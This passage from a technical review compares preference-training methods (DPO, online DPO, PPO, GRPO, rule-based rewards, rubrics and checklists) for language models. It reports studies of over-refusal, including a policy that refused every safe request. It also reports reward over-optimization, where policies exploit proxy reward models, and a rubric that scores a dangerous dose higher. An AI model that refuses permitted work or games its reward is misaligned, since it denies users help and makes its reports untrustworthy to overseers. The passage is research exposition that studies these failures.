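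Online sampling improves a policy only on what the reward measures, so the choice of task and reward had a large effect even with the same optimizer and fully online sampling. Training with online DPO on WildChat alone lowered the MATH500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both tasks together, with the answer checker for mathematics and the reward model for everything else, produced scores of 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

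Training a model on its own samples can also make its output less varied. In the mathematics runs, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities narrowed sharply under both online DPO and GRPO. Chen and colleagues show mathematically how this can happen with IPO. Under certain conditions on people's preferences, drawing a larger share of the training responses from those that people rank highly widens the gaps between the policy's probabilities for the leading responses. As a policy improves, it produces more of these responses, so training on its own samples can steadily concentrate it on a few answers.

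### Using the reward model without new responses

If the reward model provides much of the benefit, some of that benefit should be available without any new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tried to recover it offline in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They started with single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges.

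One experiment compared offline DPO with iterative DPO, using Pythia models. The iterative version first trained a separate preference model on the same comparisons offline DPO used, then trained the policy in three rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts, and the preference model picked the best and the worst.

The separate preference model matched the true preferences more closely than DPO's implicit reward did, and it was better at finding the best and worst of up to 16 new responses. When the researchers randomly flipped the preference labels in another test, the implicit reward could memorize the noise completely, while the separate model could do no better than guessing. This is what one would expect if a separate reward model tends to learn simpler rules, as the judging hypothesis assumes.

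The researchers then developed DP3O, which uses the separate preference model's predictions to train the policy on the original pairs. Ordinary DPO treats every recorded choice as 100% certain, while DP3O uses a weighted average of that 100% and the predicted probability as its target. For example, if A beat B and the preference model gives A a 70% chance of winning, equal weights set the target at 85%. If the policy's implicit reward favours A more strongly than that, training weakens the preference.

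| Training | Accurate labels | 30% label noise | 45% label noise | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

The percentages are win rates for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, averaged over two sets of opposing responses. With accurate labels, DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. The paper calls the two comparable, which understates a difference of 4.7 points.

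The improvement over DPO seems to come from what the preference model has learned. Two methods that soften every label by a fixed amount did worse than ordinary DPO, and DP3O did worse when it took its probabilities from an implicit reward. The gains were smaller on larger models. When trained on UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score 2.5 points higher with DP3O than with DPO, and Llama-3-8B's was 1.1 points higher.

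DP3O uses the preference model only on responses that were already in the dataset, while iterative DPO also uses it to judge new responses. Because the preference model and the new responses work together in iterative DPO, their effects cannot simply be added up, with each credited for half the benefit.

The results with noisy labels show how much this combination depends on the preference model. With 45% label noise, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, far below offline DPO. The preference model had learned from unreliable labels, and each round trained the policy on more of its mistakes. DP3O was less affected because an uncertain preference model gives probabilities close to 50%, which have little influence on the policy.

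### How much online DPO achieves without policy gradients

Unlike PPO and GRPO, online DPO is not a policy-gradient method, yet it produced the whole gain of 10 to 12 points in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* with a single batch of new summaries.

In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, with GPT-4o as the judge for general requests, online DPO improved on offline DPO by more than GRPO did on three of the five benchmarks. GRPO improved more on the other two, where online DPO's improvement was 85% (AMC23) and 76% (Arena-Hard) as large. These figures come from one 8-billion-parameter model, but they agree with He and colleagues' comparison of online methods.

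Policy gradients may still have an advantage in some settings. They did better in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests on general conversation and, by a much wider margin, in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues' results on mathematics suggest that Xu and colleagues' iterated DPO could have done better with more frequent refreshing, but Lanchantin and colleagues did not test online DPO on code.

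## What a separate reward lets developers control

One common reason for keeping a separate reward is that developers can split it into parts, a benefit that benchmark averages don't measure. If one function scores how helpful a response is and another scores how badly it breaks the rules, a developer can read both scores, change how much each one counts, or set a limit on one of them. In a stored comparison, the judge has already combined helpfulness and rule-breaking into a single verdict.

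### The argument for an adjustable reward

Suppose a developer scores responses with

reward = helpfulness − w × rule violation.

If the reward is helpfulness minus w times a violation score, the choice of w can change which response ranks higher. Response A has a helpfulness of 0.9 and a violation score of 0.4, while response B has a helpfulness of 0.7 and breaks no rules. A scores higher when w is 0.3 (0.78 to 0.70), but B scores higher when w is 0.6 (0.70 to 0.66). The order changes at w = 0.5, and the developer can move w past that point without collecting new judgements.

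If the developer had stored only the label "A beats B", that label would now be wrong. An unknown number of other labels would also be wrong, because whether a label should flip depends on two scores that nobody recorded. The label also omits the size of the difference. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by 2.2 when w is 0.3 and by 0.67 when w is 0.6. Lambert points out that ordinary DPO gives every pair equal weight, although judges can record more than which response won.

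In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) put written safety rules directly into the reward and report that this made the model's behaviour easier to control and update. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safe RLHF* that scoring helpfulness and harm separately lets developers adjust the balance between them during training.

Neither team was comparing RLHF with DPO. Mu and colleagues object to turning rules into comparisons at all, because details of the rules can get lost, and classic RLHF includes that step too. The developer in the example can reweight helpfulness and rule-breaking because they have separate scores. A reward model fitted to overall verdicts mixes them in one number, just as the verdicts do, so it wouldn't give the developer that control either.

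OpenAI instead advises customers to choose between reinforcement learning and DPO by the type of task. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the developer supplies a program that scores every response, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends that service for complex tasks with measurable feedback, and DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and politeness. OpenAI's *Model optimization* adds that reinforcement fine-tuning requires experts to agree on the ideal output, and gives diagnosis from medical guidelines as an example.

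This advice depends on whether anyone can measure quality, not on how much control a developer wants. *Fine-Tuning Techniques* even lists compliance with legal and safety standards among the uses of DPO. The advice also won't be useful as product guidance for long. According to OpenAI's guide to DPO, the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform, and existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027.

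### Setting a limit on harm

Dai and colleagues built a training method that scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then compared responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A response explaining how to become a serial killer could therefore win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness, and the dataset included both results.

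The researchers fitted an ordinary reward model to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model to the harm data. One part of the cost model's loss uses the Bradley-Terry model to rank the more harmful response higher. The other part pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. This second part is needed because a limit on harm requires a score with an absolute meaning. Comparisons alone could not have fixed the zero point, since Bradley-Terry depends only on differences between scores.

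Training then maximizes the average reward while requiring the average cost, plus a safety margin d that the developer chooses, to stay at or below zero. In practice, the policy maximizes

average reward − λ × (average cost + d).

The coefficient λ plays the same role as w in the earlier example, but the developer sets a limit on the policy's average cost instead of setting the weight directly. Training then adjusts λ to meet that limit, raising λ while the average cost is too high and lowering it once the policy meets the limit.

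Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a model fine-tuned from Meta's first LLaMA. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human raters also found the final model more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale, which converts head-to-head wins into ratings. The researchers collected new human labels in each round and added new adversarial prompts from the second round on, so the constraint produced only part of the improvement.

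Two smaller experiments tested parts of the design separately. In one, the researchers replaced the adjustable λ with a fixed weight and tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the self-adjusting λ. A developer who can set any weight may therefore still have trouble finding a good one.

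In the other experiment, crowdworkers gave a single overall preference for each pair of responses instead of judging helpfulness and safety separately. The researchers trained a policy on those preferences with ordinary RLHF. It became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. The crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone. Asking separate questions produced more consistent labels, and a developer who plans to use DPO can ask separate questions too.

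The two scores carry different information. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the labelling scheme that Dai and colleagues followed, reports no significant correlation between a response's helpfulness score and its safety label.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but found this impractical and limited the average cost instead, so individual responses can still be harmful. For example, four responses with costs of −1, −1, −1 and 2 average −0.25, which meets a limit of zero although the last one is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) starts from this distinction between safe responses and a safe average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee meeting even the average limit,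 and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee.

Any such guarantee also depends on how accurate the cost model is. In the first round, the model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe, but its accuracy was about 85% in the next two rounds, which used harder prompts.

### Rules for refusing requests

A developer with a detailed written policy might prefer to put the policy into the reward and skip most of the labelling. Mu and colleagues describe why OpenAI wanted to do this. When annotators ranked replies to people who mentioned self-harm, some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. Correcting a preference like that usually means relabelling old data or collecting more.

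The rule-based reward breaks the content policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "criticizes the user" or "complies with the request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. Rules classify combinations of these statements as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each kind of request. For example, a request for criminal advice should get a brief, polite refusal, while a question about the history of a slur should get an answer.

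The researchers add a weighted sum of about 20 of these probabilities to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To set the weights, they had a language model write good and bad responses to each prompt, ranked the responses by the rules, and chose weights that made the total reward reproduce the ranking. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the instructions for the grading model.

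They compared three policies of a size comparable to GPT-4, all trained with PPO. Human evaluators judged the responses.

| Training data for safety | Responses free of disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score combines the first two columns and is high only if both are. The policy trained with the rules scored 5.4 points higher than the one trained with the human comparisons, but only 1.3 points higher than the one with no safety training. The benefit of safety training was clearer on unsafe prompts from WildChat, where an automated check found 69% of responses acceptable without it, 96% with the rules and almost 100% with the human comparisons. Training with the rules therefore made responses slightly less safe than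 training with the human comparisons, but led to far fewer needless refusals.

The first policy trained on the human comparisons refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data included a refusal marked as a bad response, so the reward model had seen many more good refusals than bad ones. The comparisons also made up only 1% of its training data. The researchers repaired the dataset by adding bad refusals by hand, and the table shows the much better result from the repaired version. The rule-based reward penalizes a needless refusal whenever the policy writes one, however rare refusals were in any dataset.

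Changing the weights also had roughly the effect a developer would expect. In a test on smaller policies, the researchers set the weights by hand and then multiplied them all by ten. The share of refusals in the ideal style rose from 2.9% to 67.5%, and the share of safe requests answered fell from 90.3% to 87.7%. The fitted weights did better than either setting on both measures.

How well the rules work depends on the model that checks them. The largest grading model judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%, and policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests. Changing the proportion of training prompts that called for a refusal also shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal, even with the rules unchanged.

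Both safety-trained policies used PPO, so the results support writing rules into a scorer over fitting a reward model to comparisons. Mu and colleagues did not test whether DPO would have done as well on pairs ranked by the same rules. They expect rules to be harder to define for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, and suggest combining a few rules with a reward model that judges the rest.

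### Rubrics for individual prompts

Rules like these apply to a whole category of requests, whereas a rubric is a checklist of what a good response to one prompt should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) used rubrics to reward responses to medical and scientific questions. A language model read a reference answer to each question and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Another model graded responses against these criteria, and GRPO used the grades to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

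They tested two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. The explicit version checks each criterion separately and adds up fixed weights: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The implicit version gives the whole rubric to the judge and asks for one rating from 1 to 10.

Rubrics improved the policy considerably. Each policy was trained with GRPO and tested on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded by criteria that doctors wrote. The policy trained on the judge's unaided ratings scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written from a reference answer raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%. With rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer, the policy scored only 32.0%. Much of the benefit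 therefore came from expert knowledge in the reference answers.

The results are less encouraging for precise control. The implicit version, in which the judge decides how to combine the criteria, did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues say that explicit weights offer more control but can be brittle and hard to tune. Developers could see and edit the weights, but the weights made little difference to the trained policy, which scored 37.2% with importance labels in the rubrics and 38.8% without them.

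One of the paper's rubrics suggests how a weighted sum can go wrong. It grades answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient over four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe answer is about 150, because correcting the imbalance too quickly is dangerous. The criteria's explicit weights total 5.3 points. A response could earn 2.7 points (0.51 of the total) by applying the formula correctly, showing its steps, citing the patient's data and mentioning that such a severe imbalance needs cautious treatment, while still recommending all 780 units. A response that recommends 150 units and explains the danger but shows no calculation earns 2.6 points (0.49). The dangerous response therefore scores higher, even though the safe dose is an essential criterion.

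Rubrics can also be useful where a program can check the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining answer checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions produced better results than using either alone.

### When changing a weight has little effect

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *GDPO* whether changing a reward's weight changes behaviour as intended. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on competition mathematics with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Programs computed both rewards, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the results.

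With equal weights on accuracy and length, GRPO quickly shortened the model's responses. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the share of responses over the length limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 55.4% to 50.2%. A developer who cared more about accuracy would lower the weight on length. Cutting it to 0.75 and then to 0.5 changed the share of long responses by less than half a percentage point. The responses became clearly longer only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

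The researchers say this happens because staying brief is much easier than solving the problem, so the model learns it first whatever the weight. The way GRPO normalizes rewards is another reason. If every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in the length term, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that term's weight. A length reward with a weight of 0.25 then has the same effect as one with a weight of 1.

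GRPO also loses information about the size of differences in reward. In a group of two, the response with the higher reward gets an advantage of 0.71 and the other gets −0.71, however large the gap. If responses A and B from the earlier example formed such a group, raising w from 0.1 to 0.4 would not change their advantages, and raising it past 0.5 would swap them. A stored label also discards the size of the gap. Larger groups preserve more of this information, but different combinations of rewards can still produce identical advantages.

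The method that gives *GDPO* its name normalizes each reward separately before adding them together. It improved accuracy in most tests, but on its own it didn't make the reward weights reliable. The researchers had more success when they changed the reward to give credit for length only if the answer was also correct, so that the model got nothing for a short, wrong answer.

| Training | Accuracy on AIME | Responses over the limit |
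|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

After this change, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of long responses, as a developer would expect. The same method would fix the bicarbonate rubric. If the other criteria counted only when the recommended dose was safe, the dangerous response would score zero.

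A separate reward gives developers something to adjust, but they may have to change its structure before changing its weights has the intended effect. They also have to train a policy to see whether it does, because the reward formula alone doesn't show which behaviour the model will learn first.

### Giving credit to individual steps

In a long task, a single judgement has to cover even more steps. Suppose an assistant handles a refund by finding the order, checking the return policy, quoting the wrong amount and then correcting it. If a judge prefers this conversation to another one, DPO treats all of it as preferred, including the wrong amount. Song (2026), in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, considers one overall judgement enough for short tasks but not for long ones, where errors and merits are unevenly distributed. With a score for each step, training could discourage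 the wrong quote and encourage the other steps.

Reinforcement learning doesn't provide scores for individual steps by itself. With one reward per response, GRPO gives every token in that response the same advantage. PPO's value network can distribute credit more finely, but it is hard to train. Someone still has to judge the steps, and Gunjal and colleagues note that labels for individual steps are expensive to collect. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using criteria from subject experts as a cheaper way to give agents more frequent rewards.

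Rewarding only the final result also gives credit for luck. OpenAI warns customers that the training signal becomes too noisy if a model can earn a high reward by guessing, and suggests replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics that deduct points for faulty reasoning in mathematics, even when the final answer is right.

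Detailed rewards left accuracy on multi-turn tasks low in experiments by Liu, Dong and colleagues. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call external tools, with one reward for output format and another for choosing the right tool and filling in the right values. Average accuracy rose from 31.9% to 40.9%, but accuracy on multi-turn tasks rose only from 1.4% to 4.6%. The rewards were based on comparing the model's calls with a list of correct ones, so they could not account for a step that was useful mainly because of what it made possible later.

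Developers can also give DPO information about steps by using the conversation so far as the prompt and recording which of two next messages is better. OpenAI's DPO service does not support this for longer conversations because each example can contain only one turn, but the DPO loss has no such restriction. Both methods need judgements about steps, and the main advantage of a scorer is that it can judge steps in new conversations.

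### Building the same control into DPO

The weight w in the first example does not require reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer has comparisons of helpfulness alone, plus a violation score v for each stored response. The policy should maximize helpfulness minus w times v, so its implicit reward should equal that total. Helpfulness is then the implicit reward plus w times v, and the developer can fit the comparisons with

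P(A is more helpful than B) = σ( implicit reward of A − implicit reward of B + w · (v(A) − v(B)) ).

In the example, A is more helpful by 0.2, but its violation score is 0.4 higher. At w = 0.6, the best fit sets the gap in implicit reward to 0.2 − (0.6 × 0.4) = −0.04, so the policy learns to favour B slightly. The stored label still correctly marks A as more helpful. To change the balance, the developer changes w and trains again.

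This is the idea behind multi-objective DPO. Length-regularized DPO uses the same formula but replaces the violation score with the number of tokens. A longer response then has to be preferred more strongly before the policy moves towards it, because the formula attributes part of the preference to length.

Safe RLHF also has direct versions. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a limit on harm to DPO. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another, SafeDPO, as solving the safety-constrained problem by supervised learning. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, so a developer could adjust the balance without retraining the model.

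Developers can also change the labels without collecting new judgements, provided they kept the original judgements on each criterion separate. The SafeRLHF dataset has separate helpfulness and safety labels for each pair, and Xu and colleagues combined them with a rule that put safety first. A different rule would have produced a different training set from the same judgements. If the crowdworkers had given only an overall preference, no rule could have recovered their separate judgements of helpfulness and safety.

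Selecting pairs gives developers cruder control. Xu and colleagues concluded that their filtering of the same data hurt helpfulness by removing good examples. Other methods keep every pair and record how clear each win was. Song describes one, MMPO, that gives DPO a graded target instead of a simple win or loss, restoring some of the information about the size of the gap.

Offline DPO applies the weight w only to stored responses, so it cannot penalize a new kind of violation that appears during training. A scorer that checks responses generated during training can penalize such violations, as long as it detects them.

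### Qualities that people recognize but cannot easily specify

Separate scores are useful when developers can say what they want, but for many qualities of writing they can't. A reader may see immediately that one reply sounds warm and another sounds like a sales pitch, but struggle to write a rule that would separate such replies in many other cases. To make a comparison, the reader only has to recognize which reply is better. Comparisons can also capture how qualities interact, such as when a joke works in a casual answer but would be out of place in a condolence letter.

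This makes comparisons well suited to character training, which shapes a model's tone and persona. *Fine-Tuning Techniques* describes an invented company, Good Vibes Corp, that wants an enthusiastic customer-support assistant. GPT-4.1 mini answers 500 customer questions twice, once instructed to be extremely friendly and once to be terse and show no empathy. DPO then trains the model to prefer the friendly replies, using a prompt that contains only a neutral description of the model's role.

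The same guide writes the quality down as a five-point scale for enthusiasm, which a judge uses to measure the results. A polite, pleasant reply with no obvious enthusiasm scores 2, and a warm reply with at least one emoji, exclamation mark or upbeat phrase scores 3. The scale may be adequate for measuring progress, but a policy trained directly against it could gain a point on many replies by adding an exclamation mark.

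Comparisons have this problem too, because they also mix the intended quality with others. In the guide's sample pair, the friendly reply contains several emojis and is many times longer than the terse one. Training on such pairs with DPO could teach the model to favor emojis or long messages. To avoid this, people would have to choose pairs that differ in warmth but match in length and punctuation, which takes some of the same effort as writing a rubric.

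The example also weakens the claim that comparisons are hard to change. The developer controls the persona through the two sets of instructions that produced the replies, and could make the assistant calmer by rewriting them and generating 500 new pairs automatically. Relabelling is a serious obstacle when people make the judgements, as in the hotline case, but a minor one when a model can make them from a written description.

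### Using a scorer without reinforcement learning

If developers' control comes from the scorer, they should keep it when they change the optimizer. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) provides the best evidence that they do. Its method is called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, but it trains the policy with offline DPO.

The researchers had a language model write a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions and give every item a weight from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then wrote two responses to each instruction. A larger model scored both responses on every item, with help from a program for items that code could check, such as the number of commas. The response with the higher weighted average won. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them.

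| Source of the preferences used for DPO | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Same judge, without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Both benchmarks test how well a model follows detailed instructions. Little changed except the source of the preferences, and only the checklists improved both scores. But on AlpacaEval, which measures general preferences between chat responses, the Skywork reward model did much better than the checklists.

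The researchers also used the checklists to correct the model's behaviour. In early experiments, it sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and suit its context, and gave this requirement the maximum weight. Because the policy learns by offline DPO, such a change requires ranking the stored pairs again and repeating the training, but nobody has to reread the responses.

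*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers working with images have used rubrics both to build offline preference pairs and to train reward models. In online DPO, the scorer also judges responses from the current policy. Guo and colleagues used this method to shorten a model's responses by rewording the judge's instructions, without PPO or a trained reward model.

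The table below compares what a developer would have to do to change a model's behaviour. Its last column applies to both reinforcement learning and online DPO.

| Intended change | Only overall verdicts stored | Separate scores for stored responses | Separate scores for fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a rule more weight | Relabel the pairs | Change the weight, rank the pairs again and retrain | Change the weight and retrain |
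| Add a new rule | Collect new judgements | Score the stored responses on the new rule | Add the rule to the scorer |
| Keep average harm below a limit | Adjust the data by trial and error | Adjust the weight between training runs | Adjust the weight during training |
| Discourage a fault that first appears during training | Collect examples of it | Collect examples of it and score them | Rely on the scorer, if it can detect the fault |

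Reinforcement learning may still have one advantage in that column, because it can use the scores themselves, while online DPO usually reduces them to a winner and a loser. Under online DPO, an answer that breaks a rule slightly can therefore have the same effect on the policy as one that breaks it badly. How much this matters is uncertain, because GRPO also discards part of the difference when it normalizes rewards, and versions of DPO with graded targets keep part of it. The experiments on rules, rubrics and checklists each used a single type of optimizer, so none measured whether the same change to a scorer has a more predictable effect under reinforcement learning than under online DPO.

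## How each method fails in experiments and in use

Developers can adjust a separate reward model, but the policy can also exploit it. DPO has no separate reward model, yet policies trained with it deteriorate similarly when trained too far, and its loss can make good responses less probable. The evidence does not show that the extra parts of the reward-based method make failure more likely overall. They sometimes make a failure easier to trace, but rarely make it easier to notice.

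### Over-optimizing a reward model

Measuring over-optimization requires knowing how good responses really are, and paying people to judge the output of dozens of training runs is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they recorded the one with the higher gold score as the winner. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one of the proxies and measured the results with the gold model.

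The proxy's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. The researchers found that this formula fitted the change in the gold score:

gain in gold score = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL.

KL is the divergence between the trained policy and the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. The score peaks when log d equals a/b − 1. By the time KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, the whole gain has gone. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the curve looks like this:

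| KL divergence | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | 1.52 | 1.79 | 1.54 | 0.79 | −0.03 |

Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the one that fitted best, and they note that it probably fails very close to the starting model. They also studied a simpler use of a reward model, which is to sample n responses and keep the one with the highest score. They fitted a slightly different curve, d · (a − b · d), to results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

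Random errors in the proxy explain part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true score and noise, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true score only 1 point above average. Under these assumptions, the true score would still rise with the proxy score, but more slowly. A decline in the true score needs another cause, such as errors that grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, or a reward model that has learned to favour an irrelevant feature.

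More data and larger reward models both helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Under PPO, the coefficient a was nearly the same for reward models of every size. The larger ones did better because their coefficient b was smaller, which makes the gold score peak higher and further from the starting model. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started better than the smaller one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

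The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to PPO's settings, and they used no KL penalty in their other experiments.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that PPO moves much further from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n selection does for a similar improvement. The paper therefore concludes that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods have optimized a policy. The same caution applies to any chart that plots DPO and PPO against KL.

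### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model of the problem, the gain in true reward can never exceed

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, K is the KL divergence that training allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that would be suitable answers to a given prompt. For example, if σ is 1, p is 0.01 and a developer has 100,000 comparisons, the second term in the minimum is 7.6, so raising K above 7.6 can't lift the limit beyond 3.9. With ten times as many comparisons, the second term rises to 9.9 and the limit to only 4.5.

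This limit applies to every way of using the comparisons, so in this simplified setting leaving out the reward model doesn't let DPO avoid it. But the setting is quite artificial because it gives every response an independent reward, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models and policies are useful because they generalize from one response to similar ones.

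The researchers therefore tested the rule on real models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true scores and trained proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score achievable with a proxy grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The simpler log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment establishes that the benefit of more data grows slowly but is weaker evidence for the exact formula.

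Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy. PPO uses more KL divergence than selection does, so developers can't take a KL limit from the formula and apply it to PPO. The general advice is that a developer with few comparisons should stop optimizing sooner, and that collecting ten times as many justifies going only a little further.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

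A policy trained with DPO can get worse with more training, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data. They used DPO, IPO and a third direct method called SLiC, which stops widening the gap between two responses once it is large enough. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

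With all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. When β was low, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while their KL divergence kept growing.

The formula from Gao and colleagues also fitted these results when GPT-4's win rates replaced the gold score, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in √KL fitted about as well, so these results share the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found, though not necessarily their precise formula.

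Larger models declined less. The 1-billion-parameter policies showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately, whereas the largest policy trained with IPO showed little or none. A developer using a direct method can therefore reduce over-optimization by changing the loss, without adding a reward model.

One cause is that the comparisons don't constrain the probabilities of most responses, as the coverage argument predicts. Rafailov and colleagues showed this by training a small network on a single comparison between two short sequences. Under all three losses, training shifted a substantial share of the network's probability to sequences outside the comparison and made both compared sequences less probable.

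Limited capacity may be another cause. The researchers found that the length of a response predicted its implicit reward much better in weaker models, and also better when training kept the policy near the reference model. They suggest that a policy with little room to change relies on simple features such as length. But policies trained with a length penalty still declined at high KL divergence, so they must have been over-optimizing something else as well.

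These results make it hard to argue that reward-based training is uniquely vulnerable. They do not show which method deteriorates first, because Rafailov and colleagues did not run PPO or GRPO. He and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO directly on HH-RLHF and found that DPO's win rate declined while GRPO's did not, but they tested a limited range of training. They also point out that errors in the reward model could have limited GRPO's gains without causing a decline.

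Over-optimization is hard to detect from either method's own training metrics. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy's score kept rising after the gold score had started to fall. For direct methods, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between a policy's win rate and either its loss or the accuracy of its implicit reward, after controlling for model size. A developer using either method needs an independent judge and regular tests during training.

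When such tests reveal a problem, having a separate reward model can make it easier to fix. The developer can ask people to judge new responses that the reward model scores too highly, add those judgements to its training data, and check the corrected model before training another policy. In DPO, the implicit reward is part of the policy, so correcting it means retraining the policy.

### When preferred responses become less probable

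The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both responses become less probable. The lost probability then goes to other responses, which can be much worse than the preferred one.

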